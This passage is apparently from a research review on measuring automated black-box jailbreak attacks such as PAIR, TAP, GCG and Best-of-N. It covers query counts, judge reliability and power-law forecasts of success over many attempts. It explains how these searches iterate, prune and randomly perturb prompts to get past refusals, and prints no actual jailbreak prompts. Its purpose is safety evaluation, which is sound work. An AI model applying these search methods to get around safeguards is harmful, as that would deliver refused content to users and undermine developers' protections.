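# Number of queries needed by automated black-box jailbreak attacks

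## What counts as a query and as a success

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. An automated attack uses a program to search for one. The program sends a prompt, reads the reply and tries another wording if the model refuses. Researchers run these attacks on sets of harmful requests to measure how well a model's safety training withstands them. They report the share of requests on which the attack succeeds and, less often, the number of attempts it took. Both figures depend on definitions that differ from paper to paper.

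Black-box access means the attacker can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output). Anyone with an account for a commercial chatbot has this kind of access.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) divides the search into three roles. The attacker, a language model, writes a prompt, and the target model returns a reply. The judge, which can be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model, evaluates the prompt and reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The attack looks for a prompt that scores 1. In PAIR, the method the paper introduced, the attacker receives each failed prompt with its reply and score before it writes the next one. Other attacks have no attacker model and try fixed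 templates or random changes to the text.

At most settings the target generates its reply with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. The natural unit to count is therefore the reply. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts one query for every independently generated reply from the target, including refusals, blocked replies and replies from a warm-up phase. Ten replies to one batched request count as ten queries. The paper counts calls to the attacker model and the judge separately.

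Some papers count queries differently. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) includes calls to the attacker model in its count, which gives 35.3 queries per successful jailbreak for PAIR and 26.4 for TAP, a relative of PAIR that searches a branching tree of prompts. PAIR makes one attacker call for each target query, so its 35.3 calls correspond to about 18 queries when only calls to the target are counted.

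### Why researchers count queries to the target

He et al. give three reasons for counting queries to the target. First, every black-box attack must query the target, whereas only some use an attacker model or an auxiliary judge, so target queries are the only resource that all the methods use. Second, access to the target is limited, because commercial providers set quotas and rate limits and monitor for abuse. Third, a tester can count replies exactly, even when the model's workings are secret.

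OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the grounds for an account warning, and continued violations can lead to restrictions or permanent closure of the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for API customers to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account, so failed attempts on different requests can add up. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to consider slowing down or banning users who repeatedly try to bypass an application's guardrails.

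In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) make the same argument from the defender's side, that each extra call gives the deployed system another chance to notice the attack and step in. They did not test how well any detection system uses those chances, so a low query count suggests that an attack is harder to catch but does not give a probability of detection.

### Success rates and averages

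An attack is run on n harmful requests, with a budget of B queries for each. It stops working on a request at the first reply that the judge labels a success. Let k be the number of requests on which the attack succeeds, and let cᵢ be the number of queries spent on request i, which is B if the attack fails. These values give three measures.

- ASR@B, the attack success rate within the budget: k / n
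- Queries per success, the measure Chao and colleagues report: the sum of cᵢ over the k successful requests, divided by k
- Average target calls, the measure He and colleagues report: the sum of cᵢ over all n requests, divided by n

Suppose an attack tries ten requests with a budget of 20. Five succeed, at queries 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and five fail.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
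| ASR@20 | 5 / 10 | 50% |
| Queries per success | (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10) / 5 | 6 |
| Average target calls | (30 + 5 × 20) / 10 | 13 |
| All queries divided by successes | 130 / 5 | 26 |

The figures 6, 13 and 26 all describe the same run. Queries per success excludes the 100 queries used on requests that failed, more than three quarters of the total. An attacker who needs one particular answer does not know in advance whether that request will fail, and one who is charged for every query must also pay for those 100.

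The query budget affects the measures differently. If the attacker raises it from 20 to 90 and no further request succeeds, queries per success stays at 6 while average target calls rises to 48. If one more request succeeds at the ninetieth query, ASR rises to 60% and queries per success rises from 6 to 20, which makes the attack look less efficient because it succeeded on a harder request. Average target calls stays at 48, since that request uses 90 queries either way.

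When every failure uses the whole budget, a reader can convert one average into the other:

Average target calls = ASR@B × queries per success + (1 − ASR@B) × B

For the example this gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 13. Dividing the result by ASR@B gives the 26.

"Attack success rate" also has more than one meaning. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success over all attempts from the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts works. If the attack in the example had made all 20 attempts on every request and succeeded once on each of the same five, its success rate would be 2.5% (5 of 200 attempts) by the first definition and 50% (5 of 10 requests) by the second. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year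 survival under the old one. More data would not fix the comparison, because the two rates estimate different things.

Menon and Cheng combine success and effort in one score, which gives a failure 0 and a success 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)², where K is the number of queries after the first and N is an upper limit on K. The penalty is very light. With N set to 20, the example's 50% becomes 49.2%, and even a success at the very end of the budget keeps about four fifths of its value. In their own experiments, PAIR used all 20 iterations every time, and each of its scores is exactly four fifths of the plain success rate (60% becomes 48% on the model Zephyr-7B, for instance), so the discount doesn't show when the successes came. A curve of ASR@B at every budget from 1 to B, which He and colleagues recommend, does show this.

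### How the judge changes the result

All of these measures take the judge's labels as given. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests from the public test set AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, assigns a risk score. The third judge is the language model Qwen3-30B, which follows the written criteria of a benchmark named StrongREJECT. It notes whether the reply refuses (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5:

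Score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A success needs a score above 0.5, so a reply with two middling ratings of 3 just misses. For PAIR the three procedures gave these success rates:

| Target | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 34% | 20% |

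Some of the gap comes from how each procedure handles several replies to one request. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any reply passed, the classifier scored one reply that a separate model had picked, and Qwen3-30B's result was the highest score it gave to any reply. Much of the rest comes from replies that neither refuse nor help. An attack that translates requests into less common languages, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, scored 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B, averaged over the three targets. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching gave the highest scores on average, but the order of the other two judges varied. DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, scored 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3-30B.

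The study is a poor guide to how often PAIR works today. It allowed PAIR at most nine replies per request, a tenth of the 90 that Chao and colleagues allowed. The target models are small, and two of them date from 2023. Qwen3-30B both guided PAIR's search and judged the final results, so its verdict is not independent. The team also did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. Most importantly, they had no validated reference labels, so readers cannot tell from the table which judge is right. The table does show that any PAIR success rate is hard to interpret unless the judge is named.

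Chao and colleagues compared their candidate judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators, who labelled 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 88% of cases. The keyword rule matched it in 80% and wrongly counted 23% of the failures as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, matched it in 76%, wrongly counted 7% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 47% of the real ones. They chose Llama Guard because they cared most about avoiding false successes and because others could rerun an open model.

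The choice of judge affects the query count as well as the success rate. If an attack stops at the first reply the judge marks as a success, it will continue past any real jailbreak the judge misses, which inflates the count, and stop too early at a false success. False successes also become more likely with more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed replies. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a real judge may repeat the same mistake or never make it on a given request. Still, a judge that looks accurate on single replies can badly distort ASR@50.

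In PAIR, the judge's score also guides the search because it goes back to the attacker model. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, ran PAIR against Qwen2-7B with a plain yes-or-no judging question and changed only the judge model. The success rate was 8%, 68% or 84%, depending on the judge. Each rate came from a separate run with its own prompts and replies, so the spread reflects differences in both the searches and the verdicts. The same would be true of results published by three laboratories that had each chosen a different judge.

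### Queries and computation

A query to a small model counts the same as a query to a large one, though the large model does far more arithmetic to answer it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore measure attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a model performs. The idea comes from computer security, where the "work factor" of a system is the computation an adversary must spend to break it. A model with N parameters that processes L tokens (words or pieces of words) uses about 2NL operations. One step of PAIR then costs

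2 × N(target) × L(reply) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input) + 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker's text)

One study ran PAIR on three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with up to ten steps for each of 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. It repeated the runs with ten random seeds and used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge.

| Target size (parameters) | Success within ten steps | Computation to reach 50% success |
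|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 15.5 TFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 97% | 33.9 TFLOPs |
| 7 billion | 97% | 38.9 TFLOPs |

The attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates on the three models, but attacking the largest took 2.5 times as much computation as attacking the smallest. The pattern held on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, where the computation rose from 18.2 to 48.3 TFLOPs.

Part of that rise follows from the formula. For a reply of 250 tokens, a typical length in these experiments, the target model uses about 0.25 TFLOPs per step at 0.5 billion parameters and 3.5 at 7 billion. Total compute would therefore rise even if both models were jailbroken after the same number of queries. It grows much less than the target's size does because the judge and the attacker model stay the same size. A higher figure can thus mean more queries, more compute per query, or both, and only a larger number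 of queries indicates that the model resisted for longer.

The absolute totals are also uncertain. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the judge's input averages 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter judge would need at least 29 TFLOPs per step to process that, but they report only 15.5 TFLOPs for the whole attack on the smallest model. The ratios between models are safer to use. The success rates may also be too high, because the judge compares each reply with the attacker's rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one of their examples, which used a different target, the original request was about pirated downloads. By the tenth step the prompt had drifted to sharing open-source software, and the judge recorded a success.

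He and colleagues object to computation as the common measure for other reasons. Outsiders generally cannot find out how many operations a closed model uses to produce a reply, and closed models are the usual reason for a black-box attack. A single total also hides where the work took place. An attack that does most of its computing on the attacker's own machine could use the same number of FLOPs as one that sends the target hundreds of prompts, but only the second is exposed to the provider's monitoring. They keep target queries as the main budget and report attacker calls beside it. They acknowledge that this count leaves out the length of the texts, the price of access and the human labour behind hand-written templates, and that their protocol does not yet cover attacks that take several turns of conversation.

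## How PAIR and TAP search, and how many queries they used

Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR in October 2023 as a more efficient alternative to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues had published that July in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a 20-token suffix, usually gibberish, to the unchanged harmful request. It searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

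GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients. At each step, it uses the gradients to pick the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising for each position in the suffix. It then draws 512 single-token changes at random from these, computes for each one how likely the model is to begin its response by agreeing to the request, and keeps the best. A standard run has 500 steps of 512 candidates each, which gives the 256,000 queries that Chao and colleagues listed for GCG.

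GCG's figure of 256,000 queries is a fixed setting, so it doesn't show how soon a working suffix first appeared. For each candidate suffix, GCG only computes the probability of one fixed opening to the reply, rather than generating a full reply. The running times differed much less than the query counts. GCG took about 150 minutes on one A100 graphics processor and PAIR took about five, a ratio of 30, while their query counts on the open model Vicuna differed by a factor of about 21,500.

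An appendix in the July 2024 version of the PAIR paper lists 5,120 queries for GCG, equal to ten steps of 512, instead of the earlier 256,000. The introduction also reduces PAIR's claimed improvement from more than ten-thousand-fold to 250-fold. GCG's success rates are unchanged, at 98% on Vicuna and 54% on Llama-2, so the revision looks like a change in how queries were counted rather than a new experiment.

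GCG can also reach closed models indirectly. Zou and colleagues trained suffixes on open models and sent them to commercial ones, trying up to four suffixes on each of 388 requests. At least one worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. The target received at most four queries per request because the compute-intensive search ran on the attackers' own machines. A few months later, Chao and colleagues found that only 10% of the suffixes that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, and 4% on GPT-4. They suspect that providers had patched their models. They also fitted each suffix to one request and one model, whereas Zou and colleagues had fitted theirs to 25 requests and several models at once.

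### PAIR's loop

PAIR needs no gradients because a language model rewrites the prompts. In each round, this attacker model writes a short critique of its last attempt and then a new prompt. The target receives only the new prompt, while the attacker's conversation history keeps every failed prompt with its reply and score.

Each such conversation is called a stream. The July 2024 version of PAIR runs 30 streams of at most three rounds each, so a request can use up to 90 queries. Each stream starts from scratch, and randomness in the attacker's output makes the streams diverge.

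The published average of 10.0 queries per success on Vicuna is only possible if the count stops at the first successful reply, as if the prompts were sent one at a time. The streams can in principle run simultaneously, but thirty of them would then send 30 queries before the judge had scored the first round. Running them this way would take less time but use more queries.

### The results, and the "twenty queries" of the title

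Chao and colleagues ran this version on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, with Llama Guard as the judge. The targets were 2023 models, all long since superseded. The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs. The other two are calculated from those, assuming every failed request used all 90 queries.

| Target | ASR@90 | Queries per success | Average target calls | All queries divided by successes |
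|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 19.6 | 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 60.9 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58.2 | 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 88.6 | about 2,200 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 87.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none | 90 | none |

Queries per success can be misleading, as the Claude-1 result shows. At 13.7, Claude-1 looks like an easier target than GPT-4, but with failures included, each success took about 2,900 queries, roughly 24 times as many as for GPT-4. The 13.7 comes from three requests that took 41 queries in total. One more success would lower the 2,900 to about 2,200, and one fewer would raise it to about 4,400, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. It is also an average over many different requests, so an attacker who wants one particular answer from Claude-1 cannot count on getting it with 2,900 queries.

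Only Vicuna and Claude-1 come in under twenty queries per success in this table. The title dates from the October 2023 version, which used 50 requests from AdvBench, GPT-4 as the judge and 20 streams of three rounds, for a budget of 60. The results there were:

| Target | ASR@60 | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 11.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 |
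| Llama-2 | 10% | 33.8 |
| Claude-1 | 6% | 28.0 |
| Claude-2 | 6% | 17.7 |

Five of the seven averages are below twenty, so the title is accurate for that experiment if "twenty queries" means the average over successes. An attacker would need more than that average because failed attempts also use queries. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 62% of requests, with an average of 16.6 queries per successful attempt. Counting failed attempts, that works out to 33 queries per request tried and 53 per success. The 2023 text also states that PAIR broke GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 60% of cases, all with fewer than twenty queries, which treats an average as an upper limit.

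The July 2024 version keeps these figures in an appendix, with the PaLM-2 column relabeled Gemini even though its numbers are identical. Between the two versions, the main GPT-4 result went from a 62% success rate at 16.6 queries per success to 48% at 23.7. This isn't evidence that GPT-4 became harder to attack, because the requests, the judge and the budget all changed. A larger budget alone can raise queries per success, and so can a judge that misses real jailbreaks, as Llama Guard often did.

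### What the attacker model contributes

In the 2023 experiments, Chao and colleagues also varied parts of PAIR in attacks on PaLM-2, using the same 50 requests and a limit of 60 queries.

| Version of PAIR | ASR@60 | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna as attacker (standard) | 72% | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 as attacker | 58% | 15.8 |
| Vicuna, no examples in its instructions | 70% | 21.3 |
| Vicuna, no written critique | 56% | 16.0 |

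GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than Vicuna, although it was the more capable model. It succeeded on seven fewer of the 50 requests, in a comparison that used a single target. Chao and colleagues suggest that Vicuna did better because it had fewer safeguards, followed its instructions more closely and let the researchers control the format of its output.

The examples seem mainly to reduce the number of queries per success, while the critique seems mainly to help the attack succeed on more requests. Without the examples, the attack succeeded on almost as many requests but needed nearly 50% more queries per success. Without the critique, it succeeded on eight fewer requests but needed only slightly more queries per success, so that measure alone would miss most of the critique's benefit.

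PAIR's success also depends on the wording of the attacker's instructions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR with several instruction templates, using a single stream of three rounds. Together, the templates succeeded on more requests than the best single template, by 19 percentage points on Mistral-7B and 18 on Qwen3-0.6B. Different templates evidently succeed on different requests, but trying them all takes more queries.

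### Breadth against depth

PAIR could divide its 90 queries into 90 streams of one round, two streams of 45 rounds, or anything in between. To choose a split, Chao and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 on 30 requests with conversations of up to eight rounds. The first and second queries were the most likely to produce a jailbreak, and further rounds added progressively less. Beyond 50 rounds performance got worse, possibly because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. They therefore chose many short streams. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) likewise found that attacks on three recent Anthropic models usually succeeded within one or two refinement steps.

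Some of the decline in success rate would appear even if refinement worked well. A conversation ends when it succeeds, so the easy requests drop out early and the later rounds deal mostly with hard ones. A lower success rate in round six than in round one therefore doesn't prove that the sixth prompt was worse. Comparing different splits between streams and rounds, using the same requests and the same total number of queries, would show how well refinement works.

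In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found that many of PAIR's streams opened with nearly the same strategy. They suspect this happens because every stream begins with an identical conversation history. They also found that most of the attacker's prompts had drifted off topic, so even a fully cooperative answer would not have achieved the attack's goal. A prompt was more likely to be off topic if the one before it was.

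### How TAP searches

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the method Mehrotra and colleagues built to fix these two faults, uses an attacker and a target as PAIR does. A third model, the evaluator, acts as the judge and also checks whether prompts are on topic. The search starts from the original request and repeats four steps:

1. **Branch.** The attacker writes four revisions of each surviving prompt.
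2. **Prune by topic.** The evaluator discards revisions that no longer ask for what the original request asked for. The target never receives these.
3. **Query and score.** TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. A jailbreak ends the search.
4. **Prune by score.** If more than ten prompts remain, TAP keeps the ten with the highest scores.

The search stops after ten layers if no prompt has worked. Each prompt keeps the history of its own branch, so two branches can pursue unrelated strategies.

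TAP adapts tree-of-thought reasoning, a 2023 technique in which a language model proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the promising ones. In TAP, each step is a critique followed by a revised prompt. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which is a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each level. With one revision per prompt and no topic check, TAP is the same as a single stream of PAIR.

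If the topic check discarded nothing, TAP would send 4 queries in the first layer, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, for a total of 340. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that the check discards about half of the prompts, and they write that this brings TAP's maximum close to the 60 queries they allowed PAIR. But discarding half the prompts in every layer would still leave about 150 queries. In practice, TAP averaged 66.4 queries on Llama-2, where almost every search failed, and 116.2 on Claude 3 Opus, far above PAIR's limit.

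The topic check also shifts work from the target to the attacker and evaluator. If it discards half the prompts, each query to the target requires about two attacker prompts, two topic checks and one scoring call. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the whole attack cost less than three dollars per request on the main commercial targets.

### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP on the 50 AdvBench requests that Chao and colleagues had used in 2023. Vicuna-13B was the attacker and GPT-4 the evaluator, and PAIR had its original budget of 60 queries. The target models date from 2023 and 2024. For each attack, the table gives the success rate, the average number of calls to the target, and that average divided by the success rate.

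| Target | TAP: success, average calls | TAP: calls per success | PAIR: success, average calls | PAIR: calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98%, 11.8 | 12 | 94%, 14.7 | 16 |
| PaLM-2 | 98%, 16.2 | 17 | 86%, 27.6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 94%, 16.2 | 17 | 78%, 40.3 | 52 |
| GPT-4 | 90%, 28.8 | 32 | 60%, 39.6 | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84%, 22.5 | 27 | 44%, 47.1 | 107 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76%, 23.1 | 30 | 56%, 37.7 | 67 |
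| Claude 3 Opus | 60%, 116.2 | 194 | 24%, 55.0 | 229 |
| Llama-2 | 4%, 66.4 | 1,660 | 0%, 60.0 | none |

The averages here cover failed requests as well as successful ones, as the appendix confirms, whereas the PAIR paper averages only over successes. PAIR's average on Llama-2 is therefore 60.0 queries, the full budget, because it had no successes. On GPT-4, PAIR averages 39.6 queries here, compared with the 16.6 that Chao and colleagues reported. Most of that gap comes from the difference in definition, since 16.6 becomes 33 once each failure counts as 60 queries.

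One average in the table, PAIR's 11.3 queries on Gemini-Pro, is too low to include failed searches of 60 queries each. PAIR's success rate on that model was 81%, so the other 19% of searches would have added 11.4 queries to the average by themselves. Either those searches ended early or the average leaves out failures. Most of PAIR's averages in a separate experiment, on targets protected by Llama Guard, have the same problem, so only the success rates allow a fair comparison of PAIR and TAP there.

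TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on every target in the table above, usually with fewer queries. It used more queries than PAIR only on Llama-2 and Claude 3 Opus. On Llama-2, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests and PAIR on none. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on two and a half times as many requests as PAIR but sent more than twice as many queries, so their queries per success were fairly close, at 194 for TAP and 229 for PAIR. It is unknown how well PAIR would have done on Claude 3 Opus with a longer search.

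The size of TAP's lead over PAIR also depends on who judges the replies. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP led by 40 percentage points when GPT-4 was the judge, but by 18 points when Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, without seeing which attack had produced them. They put GPT-4's false-positive rate as a judge at 13% and found no false negatives.

### Which parts of TAP matter

Mehrotra and colleagues removed or replaced parts of TAP one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again.

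| Version | Success | Average target calls | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 | 27 |
| No topic check | 72% | 55.4 | 77 |
| No branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5 as evaluator | 4.2% | 4.4 | 105 |

Without the topic check, the attack sends more queries but succeeds less often. Only ten prompts survive each layer, and off-topic prompts take places that on-topic ones would have had.

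The version without branching writes one revision at a time, and the team ran it 40 times per request to give it a fair number of queries. They took its 48% success rate as evidence that branching helps. But if 52% of requests failed and the average over all requests was 33.1 queries, the failed ones used at most 64 queries each, or about 1.6 per run. Most runs must have ended almost at once, as the published pseudocode suggests, because a run has nothing left to revise when the topic check discards its only prompt. So this version lost most of its refinement along with its branching. The result supports keeping several candidates, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from exploring different strategies and how much from surviving the topic check.

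With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the attack's success rate fell sharply because GPT-3.5 repeatedly labeled failed attempts as successful, which ended the search early. This version averaged 4.4 target calls, the fewest in the table, but it also had the lowest success rate.

Successful prompts can also be reused on other models. Of the prompts that broke GPT-4, 64% of TAP's and 63% of PAIR's also broke GPT-4 Turbo, but none worked on Llama-2. An attacker who has already run the search on one model may therefore need only one query on another. The averages above don't reflect this saving because they are based on a new search for every request.

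## How success grows with the number of attempts

PAIR and TAP use each failure to choose the next prompt. An attacker can also just keep trying, without learning anything from earlier failures. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, meaning the target refuses the request 99 times in 100, this gives about a 60% chance of getting at least one answer within 90 attempts, PAIR's full budget.

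Some requests are much harder than others, though, and this changes the shape of the curve. Suppose half the requests in a test set have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. The table compares this mixed set with one where every request has p = 0.0505, the mixed set's average.

| Attempts per request | ASR, mixed set | ASR, uniform set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 99% |
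| 1,000 | 82% | almost 100% |

The two sets look identical at one attempt. By 100 attempts the attack has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests, and any further gain in the mixed set comes from the hard half. A single-attempt test can barely detect differences in how hard those requests are. If p for the hard requests were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, ASR@1 would fall by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, but ASR@1,000 would fall from 82% to 55%.

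### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how the success rate grows over up to 10,000 attempts. Their attack uses no attacker model. It randomly changes the characters in a request, such as by scrambling letters and switching capitals, and sends new variants until one works. They ran it on 159 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge, and manually reviewed every reply it flagged. A partial answer counted as a success if it gave relevant information.

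With 10,000 variants per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also reached 52% on a version of Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. With 100 variants, the attack already succeeded on 50% of requests on GPT-4o and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

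Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted most of their curves well:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a sets the starting level and b sets how fast success grows. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by 10^b. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply a b of about 0.28, so the divisor is about 1.9. That gives an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts and, if the law holds beyond the tested range, 88% at 100,000.

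The team tested such forecasts by fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000. For text attacks the average error was 4.4 percentage points, though the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Some curves also flattened misleadingly because the attack stopped working on a request once GPT-4o wrongly counted a reply as a success. Human reviewers later changed those replies to failures, but the requests never got their remaining attempts.

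### Where the power law comes from

The fitted power law is puzzling at first, because the failure rate for any single request should fall exponentially, as (1 − p)^N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data and found that individual requests do behave this way, and that the power law appears only in the average across requests.

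After N attempts, the attack has probably succeeded on requests whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/N and probably failed on those with p well below it. The overall failure rate therefore depends on the share of requests with p below about 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to N^(−b), so the failure rate follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the failure rate follows a power law at large N if and only if the density has this kind of tail near p = 0. In their data, Llama 3 8B had no such tail because the attack eventually succeeded on every request, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

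The number of attempts needed seems to depend partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each one took against each model. The rank correlations were 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models, but 0.3 to 0.5 between the circuit-breaker model and the others.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method, SABER. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over that distribution gives, for large N,

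1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the same law that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with α in place of b.

To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts on every request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version then starts from the measured ASR@n, which removes C:

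ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. By the same formula, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts. A smaller α means slower growth, since more of the requests are very hard. With α = 0.2, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 75%. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.

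The tests of SABER covered 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, two targets (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts (ASR@1,000) with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The largest error among the twelve combinations of attack, target and judge was about 6 points.

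The baseline is easy to beat because it takes each request's observed success rate as its true p. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so the baseline predicts it will never succeed. But only these requests can raise the overall success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The 12.04 therefore doesn't show how much SABER improves on the straight-line fit that Hughes and colleagues used.

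Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues had already proposed the same Beta-based fit in October 2025, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They also explained why fitting a straight line to a success curve is statistically weak. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A line fitted at small N can also miss a slower trend that dominates only at larger N. In their tests on jailbreaking, mathematics and coding data, the Beta fit was more accurate than a straight-line fit, which sometimes forecast success rates above 100%. The formula of Hughes and colleagues can never exceed 100%, but the other criticisms apply to it.

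Forecasts also matter for comparing attacks, because their success curves can cross. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random character changes succeeded less often at first than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by 15 attempts.

### The dispute over the power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law. A power law has the same exponent at every N, but Biroli found that the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli proposes instead that p follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising slowly as N grows.

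Biroli fitted both distributions to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen2.5 models and forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only once the expected share of unbroken requests fell below one in 1,000, which is less than half a request in a test set of 400. The choice of distribution matters more for the larger model, where the forecasts diverged within a few hundred attempts, while more requests were still unbroken.

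The experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker can't do. A smaller test with character changes showed the same structure. The main judge was also poor. Human reviewers confirmed only 14% of the replies it flagged as harmful on the smaller Qwen model. The log-normal model still did better when Biroli repeated the forecasts with a stricter judge, and reviewers confirmed 79% of that judge's flags.

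A separate disagreement concerns what happens at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that adding an adversarial string to the prompt can change the failure rate from a power law to

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

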